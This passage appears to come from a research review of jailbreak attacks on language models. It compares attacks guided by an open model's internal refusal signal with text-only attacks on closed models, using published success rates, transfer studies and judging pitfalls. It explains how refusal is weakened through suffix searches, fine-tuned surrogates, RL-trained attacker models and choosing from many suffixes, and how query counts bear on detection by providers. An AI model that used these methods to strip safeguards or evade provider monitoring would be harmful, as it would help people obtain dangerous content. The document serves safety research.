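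Working without internals doesn't guarantee success either. All three persona templates did worse than the plain request on both closed models, and so did translating the request into other languages. Sending the plain request repeatedly also achieved little. It worked 4.6% of the time on GPT-4o, so if every try had the same independent chance, 80 tries would succeed on

$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^{80} \approx 98\%$$

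of requests. The actual figure was 11%. GPT-4o evidently answered a few of the requests fairly often and refused most of them every time, so an attacker needs to change the text and not just try again.

CASCADE is the closest available comparison, but it leaves out every mechanism-guided attack, including IRIS, SCAV and AttnGCG. It shows that text-only attacks beat GCG and some of its output-level successors, which is a weaker result than beating mechanism-guided attacks. The closest substitute for them is DSN ("Don't Say No"), which searches for suffixes that make refusals less likely in the surrogate's output. On Llama-2, where Luo and Han made some of the suffixes, DSN reached 97% and GCG 42%, but on the two closed models DSN did no better than GCG. A large gain on the surrogate can therefore disappear in transfer, although the refusal term in IRIS did improve transfer to GPT-4o.

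CASCADE also leaves out multi-turn attacks. There is little evidence on these, but one of them, ActorBreaker, beat AGILE on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Luo and Han tried five of the attacks on two small closed models released in 2026, using HarmBench's 200 requests and the same query limits.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 74 | 96 |
| DSN | 2 | 28.5 |
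| Refusal suppression | 5 | 66.5 |
| SequentialBreak | 7.5 | 99.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 52 | 92 |

DSN, the only one of the five that relies on a surrogate's gradients, came last on both models. But SequentialBreak succeeded on only 7.5% of requests on GPT-5.4 mini, down from 98% on GPT-4o. Text-only attacks go out of date too, and an attacker can't easily tell which still work without trying them.

Luo and Han left the providers' strongest models out of these results, partly because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. The case against needing internals is weakest here, because it assumes that text-only methods already succeed. An internal signal could help where those methods fail, but nobody has shown that it does.

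### Training a model to write jailbreaks

PAIR starts afresh with every request. A newer approach uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker model to write prompts that a judge scores highly. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that this is difficult because the target refuses nearly every prompt at the start of training, so the prompts all score zero and the attacker model has nothing to learn from.

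Their solution requires the target's weights. They fine-tune a copy of the target until it rarely refuses, train the attacker model against that copy, and gradually restore the original weights as the attacker model improves. They compare this curriculum with direct training, which uses only the unmodified target's replies, and with an earlier method called the propensity bound. That method also uses replies from a weakened copy, but it adjusts the score for how likely the original target was to give them.

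The team trained each attacker model on eight requests for help with weapons, explosives or illegal drugs, and tested it on 39 others. The table shows how often a single new prompt succeeded, in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it met every criterion for detailed and technically credible instructions.

| Training method | Needs the target's weights | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
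|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | No | 7.0 | 56.4 |
| Curriculum | Yes | 44.2 | 54.3 |
| Propensity bound | Yes | 60.0 | 62.8 |

On gpt-oss-120b, direct training, the text-only method, did about as well as the curriculum. It can produce an attacker model that gets past refusal on more than half of new requests at the first attempt. On Gemma, two of the three direct runs achieved almost nothing, and access to the weights made a large difference. When the team trained a separate attacker model for each of the hardest requests, direct training had no successes in 11 of 12 combinations of request and target. The curriculum had the highest average in all 12, although some of its averages were below 1%.

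These results support part of each side's case. Modifying an open model can help an attacker a great deal, but none of the three methods reads activations or identifies how the model represents refusal. The attacker only needs a copy that refuses less. Burzyński and colleagues tested the prompts only on two open models, so the study doesn't show how well this kind of training works against a commercial system.

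The 56.4% may also be somewhat too high, because gpt-oss-120b judged its own replies. Other judges tended to score them lower, and no subject experts checked the instructions. A training run on several requests cost about $200, which a determined attacker could afford. Each new request then needs little more than one prompt. But training directly on a closed model would mean sending it a long series of dangerous requests, most of which it would refuse at first.

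### Queries that a provider can see

The main reply to the case for text-only attacks is that methods that learn from the target's replies have to collect them, and the provider can see every failed attempt. Luo and Han cite the risk of detection as one reason for limiting queries in their experiments. They also note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts flagged for repeated violations. A universal suffix prepared on a surrogate can avoid most of this exposure, because the attacker sends it to the target only once per request.

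PAIR needed roughly 121 queries per success on GPT-4, including failures. The text from the best version of IRIS worked on 52% of requests to GPT-4, so it needs about two queries per success. This assumes the attacker found the text without testing candidates on the target, which is doubtful for IRIS.

But any prepared text has this advantage, whether or not its author looked inside a model. On GPT-4o, the one-prompt version of Adversarial Reasoning succeeded on 28% to 42% of HarmBench requests, and a single handwritten refusal-suppression template succeeded on 28% of the requests in CASCADE. SequentialBreak's three templates together succeeded on 81.8% of requests in one run, so the best one succeeded on at least a third of that, about 27%, and possibly much more.

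IRIS reached 56% on HarmBench with one text, higher than any of these figures. Some of that lead probably comes from choosing the best of 50 texts. Andriushchenko and colleagues' template for GPT-4o reached 72% on AdvBench without a search, although they had adapted it to that model and used a different judge. Internal signals may therefore help an attacker who has only one query, but the data don't establish that they do.

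A universal text has its own weakness, because the provider can learn to recognise it. Persona prompts such as DAN once worked widely. In CASCADE, they still succeeded on at least 95% of requests to the old open model Vicuna, but they almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Luo and Han think the prompts probably fail on newer models because developers have trained those models against them. A new, unpublished suffix would avoid this for a while, but each use gives the provider another chance to notice it.

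None of these studies measured how many refused requests it takes before a provider acts, or how often that stops an attack. They show that text-only attacks often need tens or hundreds of queries, but not that this makes them impractical. If providers act quickly, attacks that use fewer queries become more valuable, and TriageFuzz is the best evidence that a surrogate's activations can help reduce the number of queries. But even its shortest runs, at 10 queries, could get an account flagged.

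## Whether different models represent refusal alike

TriageFuzz saves queries because the words that trigger refusal in its surrogate tend to trigger it in the target too. Every attack designed from an open model's internals relies on this kind of similarity. The surrogate's refusal signal can help an attacker against a closed model only if that model has a comparable signal and the same text weakens both.

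The second condition is that both models react similarly to the same string of odd tokens at the end of a request. They could differ in this even if both represent the request as harmful and refuse because of it. Meade and colleagues found no transfer even between two sizes of Llama-2. People who expect internal signals to help on closed models think that similar training gives models similar weaknesses, which sceptics doubt.

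### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 published jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest.

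To compare the models' internals, they used 10,000 harmless prompts, which kept refusal itself out of the measurement. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, then did the same in the second model. The similarity of the two models is

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of links between prompts and their neighbours. If the models agreed on 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours, they would share 50 links out of every 150 found in either model, for a score of 0.33.

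Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their score was the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first model than a random prompt that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance. No pair of models with very similar representations had a low score. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the score rose fairly steadily with similarity. Some dissimilar pairs also scored highly, so models can share weaknesses without having similar representations, at least as the study measured similarity.

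The score measures which attacks carry over, but not how many. If only 1% of the prompts worked on a resistant model, and these were the strongest 1% on the surrogate, the score would be perfect. Ability could also explain part of the pattern. Some jailbreaks disguise the request in an encoding or a rare language, which a small model may be unable to read. The same prompts would then fail on two models with similar abilities, for reasons unrelated to refusal.

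Success rates are less encouraging for attackers. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared how often GCG suffixes transferred between open models with the models' similarity on harmful prompts. Within model families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91. Between families, it was −0.34 on the same measure of similarity and −0.69 on another, meaning that suffixes tended to transfer less often between more similar models. The between-family figures are more relevant to attacks on closed models, which usually belong to a different family from the surrogate.

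Even the 0.91 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 of the 26 model pairs behind it are from the Mistral family. The Mistral models have almost identical representations, and some are very easy to attack. If every Mistral pair were both more similar and more prone to transfer than every other pair, the correlation would be about 0.73 even with no relationship between similarity and transfer within either group. Wertheizer and colleagues also left out one Mistral-family model, Hermes-2, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.78.

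The two studies are compatible if similarity affects which attacks transfer while the target's resistance determines how many do. In the *AnchorRep* tests, NeuralChat complied with between 60% and 82% of requests, whichever model the suffixes came from, while Phi-2 never complied with more than 1%.

Transfer between two models can also work better in one direction than the other, which their similarity can't explain because it is the same both ways. Suffixes made on Hermes-2 worked on 75% of requests to NeuralChat, but those made on NeuralChat worked on only 13% of requests to Hermes-2. Similarly, Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the less resistant Qwen2.5 than from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2. If suffixes generally transfer better from more resistant models to less resistant ones, closed models would be harder to attack this way, because they are often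 more resistant than the surrogate.

### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues went beyond correlation by changing how similar two models were. They used distillation, training one model (the surrogate) to imitate the answers of another (the target). The surrogate was trained on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on its own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing. The training data included none of the target's replies to harmful requests.

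They tried distillation on three pairs of open models from different families. Distilling Gemma-2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B increased similarity the most, raising the pair's score from 0.28 to 0.42. This is equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Distillation between models of the same family had almost no effect on similarity.

The researchers first tested transfer with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. They kept the prompts that were strong on the surrogate and averaged their success on the target. After distillation, this average rose in all three pairs. The prompts and the target were unchanged, so the rise came entirely from which prompts counted as strong on the surrogate. Distillation had therefore made the surrogate a better guide to which existing jailbreaks would work on the target. It might also have made the surrogate harder to jailbreak, so that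 only the most potent prompts passed the threshold. That would raise the average even if the two models had not become more similar.

A second test avoids some of this problem because it used new attack text. Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each surrogate before and after distillation, and the suffixes made after distillation transferred better in all three pairs. This is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer. Zou and colleagues' success in attacking GPT-3.5 using Vicuna is also consistent with this, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

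Distillation needs only the target's ordinary answers, which a closed model also provides, but Angell and colleagues tested no closed model. Their result also does not show that internal signals are useful. Both sets of suffixes came from a search that aimed for a reply generated with the refusal direction erased, so the comparison measures the benefit of a better surrogate. An attack with an output-level objective might benefit just as much from a better surrogate.

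### The refusal direction across models

Two models that handle harmless prompts similarly may still refuse differently. Ball and colleagues used 990,000 combinations of request and suffix on each of four models to estimate how much a suffix's push away from the refusal direction helps it transfer. With the other measured features at their averages, one standard deviation of extra push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama-2. On Vicuna, the strength of the request's alignment with the refusal direction before any suffix was added mattered more.

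Those figures describe transfer between requests on the same model. The evidence on transfer between models comes from one pair of models. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, an extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, which would raise a 5% chance to 17%. From Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2, no feature had a statistically significant effect. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successful attacks in that direction, so the data provide little evidence about this harder case.

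They also tried to use the findings to improve attacks. When they reworded requests to vary how closely the requests aligned with the refusal direction, less aligned versions were slightly easier to jailbreak. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so alignment explained at most about 3% of the variation. They also changed GCG's objective on Llama 3.2 to reward a push away from refusal. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at two of them. In a smaller test, rewarding movement at right angles to the refusal direction raised the success rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best.

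These gains are much smaller than those Huang and colleagues got on Llama-3 by adding the refusal term. This may be because the refusal term covers every layer, while Ball and colleagues define the push at a single layer. They also ran and tested their modified search on the same model, so their results don't show whether the extra push helps on another one.

A more direct test of whether models share a refusal mechanism is to use knowledge of one model to change refusal in another. Cristofano (*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, 2026) reported that an edit derived from one open model also weakened refusal in a second, often from a different family. Across eight pairs, the second model refused at least 92% of harmful requests before the edit and at most 14% afterwards. If the result holds up, refusal has a similar internal structure in quite different models.

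This result needs independent confirmation because it comes from a single-author preprint. One of the edited models has the name of a public OpenAI model, but a note describes it as an anonymised internal one. The edit also requires the second model's weights and activations. Even if two models share a refusal signal, a suffix that weakens it in one may not weaken it in the other.

### Jailbreaks that work in different ways

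A shared refusal direction would be less useful to attackers if jailbreaks succeeded for many different internal reasons. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. Those combinations account for 10,500 attempts, and the other 300 are probably the requests on their own. They trained probes on five open models to predict from the activation at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

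The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack methods they had seen in training, and over 80% of the time on three of the models. In each further test, Kirch and colleagues left one of the ten most successful methods out of training and tested the probe on it. On four models, the average accuracy of linear probes was between 41% and 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. More complex probes did no better overall. Linear probes averaged 79% on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety fine-tuning.

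They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, although they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't detect. Accuracy is also a strict measure, because a new attack method might shift all its prompts to one side of the probe's boundary. The probe would then misclassify many of them while still ranking them correctly. Accuracy below 50% suggests that something like this happened in some cases. An attack that uses a probe to compare candidate texts depends more on the ranking than on the boundary.

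The experiment tested whether probes carry over between attack methods within one model, not between models. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, which the refusal direction in IRIS does not measure. Still, if jailbreaks work in several ways, two models could share a refusal direction but differ in which attacks they resist. The success rates fit this possibility. Four different methods ranked first on at least one of the five models, and the highest success rate was over 90% of requests on Ministral but only 14% on Llama 3.2 3B.

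Kirch and colleagues also argue that a single straight direction can't capture what makes a jailbreak succeed. Shifting activations along the direction found by a linear probe raised average compliance with 100 harmful requests from 21% to 28%. Using a probe that can learn a curved boundary to guide the shift raised it to 41%. But Arditi and colleagues got far more compliance from Llama-3 8B by removing one direction, so the linear probe may have found a poor one. The comparison is rough, because Kirch and colleagues limited the strength of their changes to preserve the models' general abilities.

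Ball and colleagues found some evidence that more than one direction matters. In their combined analysis, movement at right angles to the refusal direction made success more likely on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but less likely on Vicuna and Llama-2.

The signal also changes from layer to layer. When Kirch and colleagues trained a linear probe on one layer and tested it on the others, it averaged between 54% and 67% accuracy, depending on the model. It was more accurate on nearby layers than on distant ones. This makes it harder to match a signal in the surrogate to one in the target, especially if the models have different numbers of layers.

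Wertheizer and colleagues think the relevant structure is concentrated in the middle of the model. When they trained a defence at different depths, only the one at the middle layer stopped attacks without damaging ordinary replies. This is good evidence about where to intervene, but the refusal signal could still be present in other layers.

### Training a model to differ from others

The defence in *AnchorRep* tests the shared-signal explanation. If attacks transfer because models represent harmful requests alike, making one model's representations different should protect it. Wertheizer and colleagues trained small additions to a model's weights that pushed its activations on harmful prompts away from those of a second, fixed model. The training also encouraged refusal and preserved normal behaviour. It used 30 harmful prompts and no attack texts.

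Five defended models were tested with 2,000 GCG attacks prepared on 20 open models. The defence reduced the success rate on Mistral 7B from 36.6% to 1.1%. On the other four, attacks from other models had succeeded at most 6% of the time before the defence, so there was little transfer to prevent.

Training Mistral to differ from one Qwen model protected it against suffixes from all 20 sources. Suffixes made on Llama-2, for example, succeeded 2 times in 100 instead of 41. The suffixes may all have exploited one shared structure. But the training also lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes optimised directly on the defended model by 36 percentage points, so it may simply have made Mistral harder to jailbreak in general.

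The researchers varied the strength of the push on Mistral and kept the rest of the training the same. In the table, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Push away from the other model | Similarity on harmful prompts | Transferred attacks that succeed (%) | Rise in wrongful refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0 | 32 |
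| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0 | 76 |
| Chosen for the defence | 0.28 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.5 | 49 |

Transfer disappeared even without the push, when the models were most similar. Wertheizer and colleagues call the push the core security mechanism, but these results suggest that its main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals. Circuit breakers, a defence that doesn't target similarity between models, also reduced transfer to Mistral to 1.0%, although they garbled 22% of the replies to harmless requests. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that similarity made Mistral vulnerable.

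The defence had mixed effects on attacks that reword the request. TAP did as well on the defended Mistral as on the original, and its success rate on Llama-3 fell only from 50% to 42%. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that changing a request's meaning can avoid the structure the defence disrupts. But PAIR also rewords requests, and its success rate on Llama-3 fell by 50 percentage points.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tested suffixes made for one request on unrelated requests. The suffixes worked on 51% of these with the original Mistral and 1.8% after the defence. On the original model, poorly optimised suffixes transferred about as well as highly optimised ones. The researchers infer that GCG finds a direction common to successful suffixes, and that even a weak search can reach it.

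If that is right, raising a suffix's score on the surrogate may do little to improve transfer. Zou and colleagues similarly found that success on commercial models declined in the second half of their search. But Mistral is easy to jailbreak, so a suffix good enough to work on it might fail on a more resistant model.

### Closed models from the outside

All these measurements come from open models. Providers don't share a closed model's activations, so outside researchers have to infer from its behaviour how similar it is to a surrogate. The usual evidence for similarity is that attacks transfer, so explaining the transfer by similarity is circular.

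Whether an attack transfers is ambiguous evidence about whether two models represent refusal alike. An attack might weaken refusal in the closed model exactly as it did in the open one but still fail because a separate filter blocks the reply. Another might succeed because its wording disguises the request, not because it affects the internal signal that the attacker targeted.

Researchers could instead compare which plain requests the two models refuse, much as Chen and colleagues compared open models when they designed TriageFuzz. Close agreement would make a shared signal more plausible, but two models with different internal mechanisms can refuse the same requests because their developers had similar rules.

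Only the provider of a closed model can directly compare that model's refusal signal with an open model's. Research that relies on such internal access is sometimes published. For example, Angell and colleagues cite work that traced one jailbreak inside Claude. But explaining one jailbreak in one model doesn't show whether that model's refusal signal matches an open surrogate's.

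## Whether simpler explanations account for the gain

Outside researchers can't check whether a closed model shares a surrogate's refusal signal, but they can test whether the reported gains depend on reading that signal. The best evidence of a gain comes from IRIS, whose refusal term raised GCG's success rate on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%. An attack that discouraged refusals without using the surrogate's internals might have done as well. Large gains can also come from choosing the best of many attack texts, or from a judge that scores empty replies as harmful.

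### Suppressing refusal phrases in the output

*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents DSN, an attack that discourages refusals using only the surrogate's output probabilities. DSN keeps GCG's search and still rewards an affirmative opening, but adds a penalty wherever the surrogate is likely to produce a phrase from a list of stock refusals. The reasoning, which resembles the case for the refusal direction, is that refusals are short and predictable, so they are easier to target than harmful answers, which vary widely.

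The penalty for a refusal with probability $q$ is $-\log(1-q)$, which is about 2.3 when $q$ is 0.9, 0.7 when $q$ is 0.5, and 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01. The penalty almost vanishes once a refusal is unlikely, so the search can then mainly optimize the opening. An unlimited reward for making refusals ever less likely would outweigh the rest of the objective.

DSN also gives more weight to the first words of the opening, so its lead over GCG may not be entirely due to the refusal penalty. (In the formula printed in the 2024 preprint, these weights only add a constant, which wouldn't affect the search. The code presumably applies them differently.)

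In that preprint, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both attacks on five open models. On AdvBench requests, the average success rate was 55% for GCG and 67% for DSN, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. The gain depended heavily on the requests. On Llama-3 8B, the surrogate in the IRIS experiments, it was 3 points on AdvBench, 14 on JailbreakBench and 35 on a third set. DSN added little search time, averaging 60.9 hours on Llama-2 7B compared with 60.4 for GCG.

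Transfer was much less impressive. The best DSN suffixes worked on more than 90% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo when Zhou and colleagues left out the model's default system prompt, but on none when they included it. Neither DSN nor GCG transferred to any GPT-4, Claude or Gemini model they tried. In the abstract of the published version, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe DSN's transfer to closed models as strong.

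DSN, which discourages refusal phrases, showed none of the gain that the refusal term in IRIS gave GCG on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Luo and Han later found that DSN had no advantage over GCG on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. These results weakly suggest that the gain in IRIS came from the internal signal and not just from discouraging refusal phrases. The evidence is weak because the experiments used different surrogates and ways of choosing suffixes. Zhou and colleagues compared DSN only with GCG and with the AutoDAN of Zhu and others, neither of which uses a refusal direction, and the IRIS experiments included no attack that penalised refusal phrases.

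### Choosing from many texts

An attack can look much stronger just by picking the best suffix. On average, the DSN suffixes prepared on Llama worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the best one worked on 95%.

Many of the candidate suffixes that GCG rejects during its search also work. An earlier method, AmpleGCG, trains a language model on these suffixes to write more like them. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained on about 100 times as many suffixes and filtered them with a stricter judge. For attacks on closed models, they kept only suffixes that worked on four open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families.

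With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on nine of 50 requests to GPT-4o, compared with eight for AmpleGCG. On GPT-4, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on six requests, compared with three for AmpleGCG, and on 11 when Kumar and colleagues also ended each prompt with an affirmative phrase.

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) did better in *SALSA* with a much smaller collection of 1,686 suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues had released. They trained a small network to generate similar suffixes and tried 100 of them on each of 100 AdvBench requests. They also tried suffixes drawn at random from the original collection.

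| Source of the 100 suffixes | Success on GPT-4o (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus, trained on Llama-2 suffixes | 1 | 0.2–5.4 |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, with more surrogates | 22 | 15.0–31.1 |
| Random draws from the collection | 32 | 23.7–41.7 |
| SALSA | 45 | 35.6–54.8 |

Both collections of suffixes came from GCG searches that targeted a fixed affirmative opening, not from mechanism-guided attacks. An attacker can therefore raise success on GPT-4o substantially without an internal signal, but doing so takes many more queries.

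Even the random draws did better than AmpleGCG-Plus. Rajput and Subramanyam argue that SALSA's gain of 13 points over those draws shows the network learned something beyond its examples. That may be true, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from just below zero to 26 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. They also describe the collection as successful suffixes, although the filtering they report removed only starting strings and duplicates. Much of the benefit may come from trying 100 varied texts, whether or not each one is good.

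SALSA's results on Llama-2 13B fit this explanation. One suffix per request succeeded on 5% of requests, 25 on 73%, and 100 on 96%. If every suffix had an independent 5% chance, 25 of them would succeed on

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 72\%$$

of requests, almost exactly the reported rate. A text that usually fails can thus become part of an attack that nearly always succeeds.

Repeating the plain request is a necessary baseline for such attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama-2 7B 100 times each. A language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%. Rajput and Subramanyam report no such baseline. In CASCADE, however, repeating plain requests to GPT-4o rarely worked,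 so repetition probably explains little of the 32% from random draws.

The number of tries can also reverse which of two attacks does better. Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack on Vicuna beat a storytelling template by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 replies and the template only one. When each was allowed at most five, the template won by 66% to 16%. This change also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

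Selection can't easily explain the gain in IRIS, because the versions with and without the refusal term each had 50 texts to choose from. It could exaggerate the gain, though, because the success rate of the best text depends on how much the texts vary as well as on their average. Suppose two methods both produce texts that average 40% success, with standard deviations of 5 and 15 points. If the rates are normally distributed, the best of 50 would reach about 51% for the first method and 74% for the second. But the refusal term also greatly improved success on the requests for which each text was made, so greater variability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

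### Lenient judges and small samples

How much an automatic judge overstates a jailbreak's success depends on its scoring criteria. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 replies, mostly to jailbreak prompts, and compared several automatic judges with the median human rating. The table's first column of figures gives each judge's average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second shows how closely its ranking of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

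| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| The judge used in PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of zero. For other replies, a language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

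A judge that made the same errors on every attack would not create a gain. If it recognises a share $t$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, an attack with a true success rate $a$ gets a measured rate of $ta + f(1-a)$. The measured difference between attacks 1 and 2 is then

$$(t - f)(a_1 - a_2)$$

If the judge flags a share $t = 0.9$ of harmful replies and $f = 0.2$ of harmless ones for both attacks, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 14. The judge can inflate the gain only if it flags a larger share of harmless replies, or misses a smaller share of harmful ones, for the new attack than for the baseline.

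This is a particular risk for attacks that target refusal, because they can remove the refusal without producing an answer. Suppose two attacks each get 100 replies.

| Type of reply | Affirmative-opening attack | Refusal-suppressing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal phrase | 60 | 40 |
| No refusal phrase, but no useful help | 15 | 33 |
| Useful harmful help | 25 | 27 |

A phrase list would count every reply outside the first row as a success, giving success rates of 40% and 60%. A judge that requires useful help would count only the last row, giving 25% and 27%. For the same 100 replies to the refusal-suppressing attack, changing the judge reduces the gain from 20 points to 2.

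Real experiments have come close to this. Cakar and colleagues' suffixes mostly removed refusal phrases without producing harmful help. In one of Akar's experiments on Gemma-2 2B, a suffix avoided refusal phrases on 19 of the 22 requests used to optimise it, but HarmBench's classifier counted only 10 of the replies as harmful.

The choice of judge can change how attacks compare, even when no judge relies on refusal phrases. Rajput and Subramanyam used two trained classifiers to score Weak-to-Strong and JULI, two attacks that manipulate a model's token probabilities. Weak-to-Strong led by 4 points under one classifier (28% to 24%) and by 30 points under the other (65% to 35%).

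Stricter judging can also widen a measured gain. On Llama-2 7B, AmpleGCG-Plus had an attack success rate of 96% and AmpleGCG had 93% when a single classifier judged the responses. When Kumar and colleagues required a second classifier to agree, the rates fell to 90% and 81%, so the lead grew from 3 points to 9.

The ranking of GCG and AutoDAN, the two search methods in IRIS, can also depend on how replies are scored. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on three open models, GCG scored 66% and AutoDAN 63% on a phrase list, but GCG scored 27% and AutoDAN 37% under StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers don't claim that the differences they report are statistically significant, and they did not validate their version of the StrongREJECT judge. The largest change was for translation into rarely used languages, which fell from 96% to 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies to these prompts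 only translated the request back into English.

Even a relevant answer may be worse than the model could normally give. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. Jailbreaks that were better at stopping other models from refusing tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, and the multiple-choice questions were harmless, so the jailbreaks must have made the answers worse.

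*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines this loss as the share of a model's normal usefulness that disappears after a successful jailbreak. If a model without refusal training answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and its jailbroken counterpart answers 60%, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. The measured tax ranged from almost zero for attacks that fill the prompt with examples to over 90% for rewording attacks such as PAIR and TAP.

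That weakens the case that text-only attacks make internal signals unnecessary, because some of their successes may produce answers of little use. However, Souly and colleagues rated PAIR among the most effective jailbreaks they tested. The results may differ because they chose requests that a moderately capable model could answer, while the tax experiments used mathematics and biology questions that leave less room for error. The problem may also be shrinking, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models lose much less capability when jailbroken.

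Small samples add noise that can look like a gain. With two success rates near 50% and $n$ independent requests per attack, the 95% margin of error on their difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 20 points for 50 requests, 10 for 200, and 8 for StrongREJECT's 313. Repetitive requests make the real margin larger. For example, 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Researchers are also more likely to emphasize a lucky result than an unlucky one.

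Scoring is a less plausible explanation for the results of IRIS than for those of attacks scored by phrase lists, because the judge, Llama Guard 2, checks for unsafe content and not just missing refusals. It could still have produced more false positives on texts with the refusal term, and the later check with HarmBench's classifier covered only those texts. The refusal term helped in all nine comparisons on closed models, which would be surprising by chance alone.

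### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would run the same search with three objectives. The first would reward a fixed affirmative opening. The second would add a penalty for refusal phrases in the output, and the third would instead add a reward for weakening the refusal direction. Each search would use the same starting prompt, surrogate and computing budget, and researchers would tune each objective with equal effort. A fourth objective could target a random internal direction, because Mechanistic AutoDAN sometimes worked just as well with its refusal score reversed.

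The researchers would use each objective to produce several batches of texts, to show how much the results vary between searches. They would choose the best text in each batch using the surrogate alone, then test it on a few hundred new requests to several current closed models. They would also send the plain requests equally often as a baseline. A judge that had been checked against human ratings would score the replies without being told which objective produced each text.

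If penalising refusal phrases worked as well as weakening the refusal direction, an attacker would not need to read activations. If the internal objective did better only when the researchers chose the best text from each batch, selection would be the better explanation for the gain. If its advantage disappeared when the judge required answers to give useful help, that would suggest the gain came from the way answers were scored.

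Researchers have partly tested whether simpler explanations account for the gain. Huang et al. compared searches with and without an internal refusal term on five OpenAI models, but they changed the target reply at the same time. Both Zhou et al. and Luo and Han compared DSN with GCG, but neither team included an internal objective. Cakar et al. compared a fixed opening with several internal objectives using equal search budgets, but only on one open model.

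None of these studies directly compares output-level and internal refusal suppression, and none runs the full comparison on current closed models. Adding an output-level search would take little extra computation, since DSN's penalty lengthened a GCG search by less than 1%.

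## Whether the gain survives on current commercial systems

Even if the refusal term makes a closed model comply more often, it weakens only the model's own tendency to refuse, and a commercial product may have other defenses. A classifier may screen the prompt before the model sees it, and another may screen the reply before the user sees it. The operator may have told the model what to refuse. Some models reason about a request before answering, and a provider can suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

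For a product with a filter on each side of the model, the chance that a prompt succeeds is

$$P = P(\text{passes input filter}) \times P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{passes output filter})$$

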